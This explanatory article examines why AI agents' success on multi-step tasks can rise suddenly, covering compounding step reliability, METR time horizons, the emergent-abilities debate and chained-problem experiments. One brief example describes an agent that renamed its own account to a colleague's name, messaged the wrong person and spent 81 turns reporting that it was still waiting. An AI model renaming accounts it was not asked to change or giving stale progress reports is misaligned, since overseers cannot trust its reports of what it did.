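# Compounding Step Reliability and Skill Combination as Explanations of Sudden Task Success

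## What a multi-step task is and why success on it can look sudden

A multi-step task has several parts and succeeds only if every part is done correctly. Much of the work people now give to artificial intelligence (AI) is of this kind, such as writing software or analysing scientific data. AI systems often seem to go quickly from failing such a task to succeeding at it, even though their accuracy on its individual parts has improved gradually. Researchers have proposed two families of mathematical model to explain this. One multiplies the chances of success on each part, and the other treats the task as a random combination of skills.

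Fixing a bug in a computer program is a typical multi-step task. If a user reports that the program crashes on an empty list, someone has to find the lines responsible, edit them, run the program's tests and repair anything the edit broke elsewhere. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of research on automated repair, the relevant code is often scattered across many files, and the user's report may not make the underlying cause clear.

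A mistake at any of these stages can make the whole repair fail. *AgentTrace* (2026), a paper on tracing failures back to their causes, gives a small example in which several AI agents together write a function that computes an average. In the third step, the coding agent adds a line to handle an empty list and types a single equals sign where the language requires two. In the fourth, a reviewing agent approves the code. In the fifth, the program will not run, even though the plan and the arithmetic were correct.

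*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. It never reached the routine steps of copying the code and starting the server. Either task could have continued if someone had corrected the mistake in time, for instance if the reviewer had spotted the missing sign or the agent had checked whom it had written to.

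### Models, agents and steps

The systems in these examples run on language models, which are programs that predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one). Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* describes how developers train them. The model receives a sentence with its last word hidden, such as "Fuel costs an arm and a ...", and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure calculates the loss, a number that is larger the further the prediction is from the actual word, and adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce it. The procedure repeats this for up to billions of sentences. As scale (the amount of computation, data or parameters used in training) increases, the loss falls along a regular curve. Researchers call the equations for such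 curves scaling laws.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and lets the model choose its next action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, notes that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's success rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

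In the theory of multi-step tasks, a step is one part of a task that the agent must do correctly for the task to succeed. Recorded runs are divided differently. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a thought, the action that follows it and the observation that comes back as one step. Their agents took 28 such steps on average in software repair and 33 in command-line tasks, with some runs reaching 200. These numbers do not measure how many parts the agent had to get right, because some actions only look something up and, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A later step in a recorded run may also make up for a wrong one. Anyone who applies the theory to real agents therefore has to decide what to count as a step, and that choice affects the result.

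Step reliability, written p, is the probability that the agent does a step correctly. The step error rate, written ε, is one minus the step reliability, so an agent with a reliability of 99% has an error rate of 1%. Task success is the probability that the agent completes the whole task correctly.

The simplest way to calculate task success from step reliability is to assume that the steps are independent. Two events are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses. Steps would be independent if an agent that had just misread a file were no more likely than usual to make a mistake in its next edit. If a task has n independent steps, each with reliability p, the multiplication rule gives a probability of task success of p to the power n.

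The other recurring quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next step, or the next minute, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Suppose 100 runs begin, 80 get through nine steps without failing, and 4 of those 80 fail at the tenth. The hazard at the tenth step is 4 in 80, or 5%, because the 20 runs that failed earlier are not counted. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies the idea to agents by treating a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

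### Benchmarks and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, a prominent benchmark for software repair, from problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The system receives a report and the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem, and must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

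*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) sets out two conditions for success: the tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a patch that repairs half of the fault scores zero, the same as no patch. This suits the purpose, because a half-repaired program may be useless, but it discards most of the information in a run. An agent that got 27 parts of a repair right and one wrong gets the same score as one that got nothing right. Chen and colleagues found throughout the literature they surveyed that a single pass or fail reveals less as tasks get longer.

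### What a time horizon measures

The number of steps in a task depends on who counts them, so researchers often measure a task's length in human time, the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced a measure of AI ability called the time horizon, which is the human time of the tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

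METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR would expect an agent with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

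A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, because the calculation does not use the agent's own running time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

METR also restricts what counts as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The restriction matters for any theory built on steps because it favours tasks whose parts depend on one another.

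Human time has weaknesses as a measure. The people METR hires come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The scale is uneven even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the trend in METR's horizons harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that they had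 doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### The puzzle of emergent abilities

Interest in sudden success predates agents. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers could forecast a model's loss from its scale, but not what the model would be able to do. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict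 than a given day. Loss is similarly an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Scores typically stay near chance until some scale, then climb well above it. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at a much larger scale without the redesign they had proposed.

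Wei and colleagues also found that, on six of the tasks with abrupt jumps, loss fell steadily across small models whose scores had not changed. They considered whether scoring only the final answer hides small gains that accumulate, but judged this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show why models start to get the intermediate steps right, and because similar jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks.

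In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave scoring a much larger role. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives full marks if the option the model rates most likely is correct and zero otherwise. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give nearly correct answers more credit than wildly wrong ones, the scores rose steadily instead of jumping. They also blamed small tests. A model that gets one sum in ten thousand right will probably score zero on a test of two hundred sums, and so will a model a hundred times worse, so the test won't show the improvement from one to the other. Their mathematical model reproduced the shape of the published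 curves, although it treats the tokens of an answer as independent, which they acknowledged is not true.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the reply gave no way to predict which scores would jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with one-step predictions or gradual scoring. Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of software repair. A user needs a patch that works, so a sharp rise in the all-or-nothing score is a real change for the user, whatever a finer measure would have shown.

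Later work narrowed the disagreement by separating how steep a rise is from how predictable it is. The early graphs often had only about five models spread over a very wide range of scale, so a steep curve could look like a sudden jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) includes many more models, and several of the supposed jumps appear as smooth S-shaped curves. In many cases the researchers could forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. However, the rise is still steep, and being able to forecast it does not explain why.

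### Two units of explanation

The multiplied-steps family of explanations attributes the steep rise in task success to the number of steps that must all go right in one attempt. A modest gain in reliability on each step can make a large difference to success on the whole task. Applying these explanations requires knowing how many steps a task has, how reliable the agent is on each, and whether an error in one affects the rest.

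Combined-skills explanations start from what a model can do across many tasks. A skill can be almost anything a task requires, such as dividing two numbers or recognising irony. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind developed the best-known version, which uses a skill graph, a network that links each piece of text to the skills it requires. The skills that one task requires form a skill tuple. On this account, a model may handle each skill in the tuple separately but fail to use them together, particularly if its training data never contained that combination.

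Steps and skills do not correspond one to one. An agent repairing a program may use the skill of reading error messages in ten different steps, while a single edit may require knowledge of the programming language, the date format in use and what the user meant. Analyzing a task by steps or by skills can also suggest different explanations for the same failure. If the coding agent omitted the equals sign by chance, another attempt may well succeed, but if it cannot reliably combine the skills that the line requires, it will tend to fail there again.

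## How step reliabilities multiply, and how sharp the rise in success is

An agent with a step reliability of 99% will probably fail a task of 69 steps. Under the multiplication rule, its task success S on a task of n equal and independent steps is

S = p^n

and 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times comes to slightly less than one half. At 100 steps success is down to 37%, and at 1,000 steps the agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

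Small improvements in step reliability have large effects on success in long tasks. An agent needs a step reliability of 97.7% to complete a 100-step task 10% of the time, and 99.9% to complete it 90% of the time. Anyone testing the agent on single steps would see a gain of about two percentage points, while its success on the whole task rose ninefold.

### The horizon formula

The rule also gives the length of task that an agent can manage. If H is the number of steps at which success equals some chosen rate s, then p^H = s. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides and rearranging gives

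H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which rounds the answer up because it defines the horizon as the first length at which success drops below s. An agent with p = 0.99 therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, though the longest task it completes at least half the time has 68 steps.

When the step error rate ε is small, ln(p) is very close to −ε, so

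H ≈ ln(1/s) / ε

The horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate. An agent that makes half as many errors per step can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate.

| Step reliability | Step error rate | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | First length with success below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0 | 7 |
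| 99% | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

The same gain in step reliability extends the 50% horizon far more for an agent that already makes few errors. A gain of 0.1 percentage points extends it from 69 steps to 77 if the agent starts at 99%, and from 347 to 693 if it starts at 99.8%.

The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At p = 0.99, an agent that must succeed 90% of the time can handle tasks of at most 10 steps. Since ln(1/s) is 0.693 for a 50% success rate and 0.105 for 90%, the 50% horizon in this model is always about 6.6 times the 90% horizon.

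### Lusser's law and its assumptions

Engineers used the multiplication rule long before anyone applied it to AI. They call it Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser, and use it for systems whose parts are in series, meaning that the system fails if any part fails. The reliability of such a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, provided the parts fail independently. Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, lower than either part's. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that the product is p^n when all n parts have the same reliability p.

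Assuming that every step has the same error rate is mostly a convenience. If the error rates differ but are all small, task success is about exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)), where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. This approximation depends only on the sum of the error rates, so one can replace each rate with their average.

An agent's average accuracy on steps does not determine how often it succeeds at a task, because success also depends on how its errors are spread across runs. Suppose an agent gets 99% of all steps right over many 100-step runs, and a run succeeds only if it contains no error. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs succeed. If the errors all fall in one run out of every hundred, in which the agent gets every step wrong, 99% succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, no run succeeds. Strictly, the formula pⁿ for the probability of getting n steps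 right requires only that the agent has probability p of getting the next step right whenever it has got all the earlier ones right, which is the constant-hazard model with steps in place of time.

The formula also assumes that nobody repairs an error. That is reasonable for machine parts, which do not repair themselves, but an agent can read a failed test and correct its code. Repair also makes it harder to choose n. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a task that requires twenty operations is stretched to eighty recorded ones. At p = 0.99, the formula gives a success rate of 82% for n = 20 and 45% for n = 80, so counting recorded actions would badly underestimate the agent's chance of success.

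### LeCun's argument and the reply

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, used the multiplication rule in a well-known argument against language models, which he presented in several talks, including one at MIT (LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*). It concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and use the tokens already written as input for the next. LeCun pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he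 accepted that training could reduce e but said it could not eliminate the problem.

Sinha and colleagues start from similar assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Because improvements compound as errors do, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly lengthens the tasks a model can do once it is fairly reliable. They suggest that tests on short tasks may therefore make progress look slower than it is.

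The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how hard it is to halve the error rate. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defender of LeCun's argument who pointed out that cutting the error rate in half, "a truly outstanding feat", merely doubles the length of a model's coherent text. Sinha and colleagues rely on the same doubling. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate that halving the error rate through training compute alone would take about 90 times as much compute, if errors fall as slowly as the loss does in the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula relating loss to scale. Doubling the length does seem a small gain for that much compute. But developers also improve their methods and the efficiency of their hardware, and how fast errors fall over calendar time depends on all three.

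Other replies reject the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an error rate of 1% per token would give a half-life of about 70 tokens, and 0.1% a half-life of about 700. Miranda accepts this arithmetic but doubts that errors in real systems are constant, independent and impossible to recover from. For example, a model that works with a proof checker can go back and try again when the checker rejects a step. Miranda proposes fitting a model with recoverable errors to data on success and length, to see whether it fits better than (1−e)^n.

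Another commenter on the forum post objected that a model writing out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. It is unclear whether such a text counts as correct in LeCun's tree. If it does, hardly any single token leaves the smaller tree, and e is tiny. If it doesn't, e is larger, but the formula then gives the probability that the text contains no mistakes, a stricter standard than most users need.

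LeCun has since changed the presentation. The slide was the same at the University of Washington in January 2024 (LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*), but by September 2025 it included the words "assuming independence of errors" (LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*). The formula does not appear in the slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026 (LeCun (2026), in *World Models*), although LeCun still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. In those slides he also acknowledges that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both require long outputs in which one uncorrected slip can ruin the result, so in practice e must be very small, or the models must be repairing many of their errors. The formula shows that any fixed error rate without repair limits the length of outputs, but it does not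 show where that limit is or that it will stay there.

### On which axis the rise is sharp

Whether the rise in task success is sharp depends on what one plots it against. Plotted against step reliability, it becomes sharper as tasks get longer. Success on a 10-step task rises from 10% to 90% as step reliability goes from 79% to 99%. The same rise happens between 97.7% and 99.9% for 100 steps, and between 99.77% and 99.99% for 1,000 steps. For a long task of n steps, the width of this range is about 2.2/n, so the rise is ten times as sharp for a task with ten times as many steps.

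Developers do not set step reliability directly, however. They can increase scale, and graphs of emergent abilities usually have scale on the horizontal axis, marked so that each equal distance multiplies it by the same factor. The sharpness on that axis depends on how errors fall with scale. Suppose the step error rate follows a power law in training compute C:

ε = aC^(−α)

Here a and α are positive constants, and α sets how quickly extra compute removes errors. At α = 1, doubling the compute halves the error rate. At α = 0.3, halving the error rate takes about ten times the compute. For small ε, (1−ε)^n is close to exp(−nε), so task success is

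S = exp(−naC^(−α))

Solving this for the compute needed to reach a success rate s gives

C(s) = (na / ln(1/s))^(1/α)

Dividing the compute needed for 90% by the compute needed for 10% then gives

C(90%) / C(10%) = (ln 10 / ln(10/9))^(1/α) ≈ 22^(1/α)

Multiplying many steps does not by itself make success rise suddenly as compute grows, because the number of steps cancels out. A longer task needs more compute by the same factor at every success rate, so its curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis and keeps its shape. With α = 0.3, a task ten times as long needs about 2,000 times the compute. Whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000, the rise from 10% to 90% success takes 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute at α = 1, 4.5 at α = 0.3, and nearly nine at the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15.

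Fogelson and colleagues derive the same equation for benchmark scores, with the number of tokens in an answer in place of n. They identify the curve as a Gompertz function, which is S-shaped but lopsided. Halving the error rate changes the success rate to its square root, so a success rate of 0.01% rises with successive halvings to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. On a test with a few hundred questions, the score would probably be zero at first and about 10% after two halvings. Raising success from 10% to 50% takes a 3.3-fold cut in errors, and reaching 90% takes a further 6.6-fold cut. Success can therefore seem to rise quickly from zero, even though the whole climb takes a large increase in compute.

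The power law breaks down when there is little compute, because it would eventually give an error rate above 100%. One alternative is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 and that, as Fogelson and colleagues note, other researchers have fitted to benchmark scores. If x is the natural logarithm of compute, measured from the point where step reliability is 50%, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−kx))

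where k sets the steepness. A single step goes from 10% to 90% over a range of 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k. On a task with many steps, p must already be close to 1 before the task has much chance of success. There the error rate is approximately exp(−kx), which is again a power law in compute, with k as its exponent. The range for the whole task is therefore ln(22)/k, or about 3.08/k, which is 30% narrower than for a single step.

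Most of this narrowing comes from the first few steps. Two steps narrow the range by 16%, ten by 27% and a hundred by just under 30%, and adding more barely narrows it further. If a single step takes four orders of magnitude of compute to go from 10% to 90% success, a 100-step task takes 2.8 orders of magnitude. The task reaches 50% success about 4.5 orders of magnitude later than the single step does, so the extra steps mainly delay success.

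### Exact-match scoring of arithmetic

The best-known use of the multiplication rule to explain sudden success is Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3's arithmetic. They assumed that a model with N parameters gets a single token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α is negative. The probability that the model gets every token of an L-token answer right is then that probability raised to the power L.

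To test this, they had four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy appeared to jump for answers of four or five digits. The jumps smoothed out under token edit distance, a partial-credit score that counts the tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the multiplication rule predicts.

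On a logarithmic axis of model size, however, the formula gives exact match and single-token accuracy equally steep curves. Raising exp(−(N/c)^α) to the power L has the same effect as increasing c, which shifts the single-token curve towards larger models without changing its shape. By the time exact match starts to rise, single-token accuracy has already completed most of its climb, and only the gentle upper part remains.

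GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion, and the multiplication of step reliabilities doesn't fully explain so steep a rise. If the three digits of an answer are independent steps, accuracy on each digit rose from 43% to 93%, which is already a large change. Wei and colleagues list the training compute of the two models as 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 operations, a factor of about 13. Fitting S = exp(−naC^(−α)) to the two scores gives α ≈ 0.93, several times the Chinchilla exponent. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the fitted curve predicts a score of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, and the smaller models did score under 1%. This is a weak test because it relies on only two scores and an upper bound. But if the model is right, the rise was steep because errors on these sums fell much faster than the average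 loss on text, and the number of digits affected only the amount of compute at which it happened. Wei and colleagues also record that addition and subtraction with four or five digits emerged only in the 175-billion-parameter model. Longer answers should shift the curve toward more compute in this way, but the two model sizes are too far apart to measure the shift.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticise this analysis in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They question whether edit distance measures skill at arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one wrong token but is out by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of their larger test on a logarithmic scale of accuracy, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. A logarithmic scale is good for showing that small models do better than zero, but poor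 for judging whether the rise is gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test statistically how well their formula fitted, so the geometric decline supports the multiplication rule only roughly.

Evidence is mixed on the wider claim that emergence is a product of scoring. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang examined thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth measures, including the Brier score, miss the ability in question. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values of 1 and 0, so lower is better. On four-option questions with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first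 option averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter averages half that, 0.75, though neither model uses the question. The paper's three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, still showed jumps under the Brier score on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. The multiplication rule does little to explain these jumps, because choosing one option is a single step.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Berti and colleagues describe, offer one reason. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting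 and addition, varying only the random starting conditions at each size. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. The average reliability of many training runs can therefore improve gradually even when each model either learns the skill or does not, and a graph with one model at each size may show a jump or a smooth rise depending on which runs it includes.

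## Testing the multiplication rule on chained problems

The cleanest test of the multiplication rule uses chains of separate problems. Researchers measure how often a model solves each problem alone, then link the problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next, and count how often the model gets the whole chain right. Each problem is one step, so the researchers know both the number of steps and the step reliability, which nobody knows exactly for a task like repairing software.

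If errors are independent and linking the problems doesn't change their difficulty, accuracy on the chain equals the product of the accuracies on the separate problems. Accuracy below the product suggests that linking makes the problems harder. Accuracy above it suggests that successes tend to occur together, as happens when a model's errors all fall in the same few runs, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands the instructions.

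### Chains of grade-school problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, ran an early version of the test with 1,200 two-problem chains. They took the problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one chain, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the second uses that number as the volume of a locker. The substitution changes the second problem's answer, so a model can't simply recall the published one. The researchers also measured accuracy on the altered second problems alone. They defined the reasoning gap as

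Δ = S_chain − S₁ × S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the separate accuracies. Most models fell short of the product. The cheaper models in a family had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as the expensive ones, although they did nearly as well on single problems.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds longer chains from the same benchmark. In one, Weng earns $10 by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She already has half the price and gets $45 from relatives, so she needs another $5. That answer sets the length of James's letters. He writes five pages to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. A mistake about Weng's pay would carry through to the number of pages.

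Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, solved 82.79% of single problems. The multiplication rule predicts 0.8279² = 68.5% for two linked problems and 0.8279³ = 56.7% for three, but the model solved 35.1% and 20.1%.

| Problems in the chain | Predicted by the product | Lowest possible if linking leaves each accuracy unchanged | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 65.6% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 48.4% | 20.1% |
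| 4 | 47.0% | 31.2% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 14.0% | 3.6% |

The model must have been less accurate on problems inside the chains than on the same kind of problem alone, because dependence between errors cannot explain a shortfall this large. If its error rate had stayed at 17.21%, it would have failed at most 34.42% of two-problem chains, even if no chain contained two errors. It would therefore have solved at least 65.6% of the chains, but it solved only 35.1%.

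Motwani and colleagues describe the extra difficulty with a second factor. If s_j is the probability that the first j answers are all correct, then

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

where σ_j, a number between 0 and 1, is the reliability of whatever a chain of that length requires beyond solving its problems, such as keeping track of earlier results. They suggest that σ_j may decay as chains get longer. Their figures imply values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems, so linking was costly at every length, but the cost did not grow steadily.

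### Chains of competition problems

*R-Horizon* (2025) applied the test to 25 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Its mathematical chains link problems by simple addition or subtraction. In one chain, the correct answer to the first problem is 809, and the second problem gives the length of a walk in hours as that answer minus 805, which equals the 4 hours in the original problem. A chain counts as correct only if every answer is correct. The predicted accuracy is the product of the model's success rates on the individual problems in the chain, so it accounts for differences in their difficulty.

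DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, but only 24.6% of chains of five problems. The multiplication rule predicts about 51% for the chains, which is the model's average accuracy raised to the fifth power. If its accuracy on each problem had stayed the same, it would have solved at least 36.5% of the chains, even with every error in a different chain.

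The shortfall varies greatly between sets of problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 93.7% on single problems from the 2024 AIME to 69.2% on chains of five, close to the 72% that its average accuracy predicts. On the 2025 problems it fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, against a predicted 67%. *R-Horizon* attributes the steeper fall to harder problems, but the scores on single problems hardly differ. The 2025 problems may need longer working, or the model may have seen more of the 2024 problems in training. Memorisation is plausible because the links between problems restore the original numbers. Some models gave the right answer to the last problem in a chain after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be impossible without recalling or guessing a number.

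### Long problems with tractable steps

*LongCoT* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,500 long problems that experts designed in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and a checkable answer, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can manage each step by itself, but at the benchmark's release, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores do not show what current systems can do.

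The benchmark's designers conclude that failures reflect limits on long reasoning, since each step is tractable. But ordinary compounding could produce the same scores. Most people would call a step tractable if a model got it right 97.7% of the time, yet at that rate the model would complete only about 10% of 100-step problems. Testing whether the models did worse than the multiplication rule predicts would require their success rate on every step of each problem.

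### Training on chains and on longer tasks

Training can greatly improve accuracy on chains while barely changing accuracy on single problems. *R-Horizon* describes an experiment with R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and MATH500, a set of competition problems. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

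| Training | Single problems | Chains of eight: predicted from the average | Chains of eight: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Practice on chains of four raised success on chains of eight more than fourfold, while accuracy on single problems rose by one percentage point, not the roughly five points the multiplication rule would have predicted. Motwani and colleagues found a similar pattern. With equal amounts of computation, a model trained only on single problems solved 86.8% of single problems and 37.1% of two-problem chains, while one trained on chains of gradually increasing length solved 86.0% and 58.5%. Success on long tasks can therefore jump without a matching gain in step reliability, at least when step reliability means accuracy on isolated problems.

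Starting with short chains matters because errors compound over long ones. If the model is rewarded only for a correct final answer and almost never reaches one, training has almost nothing to reinforce. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts on full-length chains, but only linearly if training moves up one length at a time. In their experiment, training only on chains of five problems lowered accuracy on those chains from 3.6% to 1.5%, whereas gradually lengthening the chains raised it to 9.8%.

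Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Length alone made training unstable. The agents seldom came across a successful sequence, and when they did, it was hard to tell which actions had caused the success. Kim and colleagues made training more stable in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation by bundling several actions into single commands or dividing the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on the shorter versions could often complete longer ones without further training, which the researchers call horizon generalization.

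Such transfer can fail. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step tasks, completed 20 out of 20 tasks at that length, 5 out of 20 with eight steps and none out of 20 with sixteen. A constant step reliability does not fit these results. If the model succeeded on a quarter of eight-step tasks, it should succeed on half of four-step tasks, and its probability of completing all 20 would be about one in a million. When trained at the longer lengths, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 17 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks, so it was able to learn tasks of both lengths.

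### When the product is too low

Agents can also do better than a product of success rates predicts. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined a method that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for tasks at which agents rarely succeed. It divides a task into milestones M₁ to Mₙ, measures how often an agent reaches each one after completing those before it, and multiplies the results:

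P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each rate is conditional on earlier success, so the steps need not be independent. The formula holds only if the agent must pass every milestone in the stated order to finish the task.

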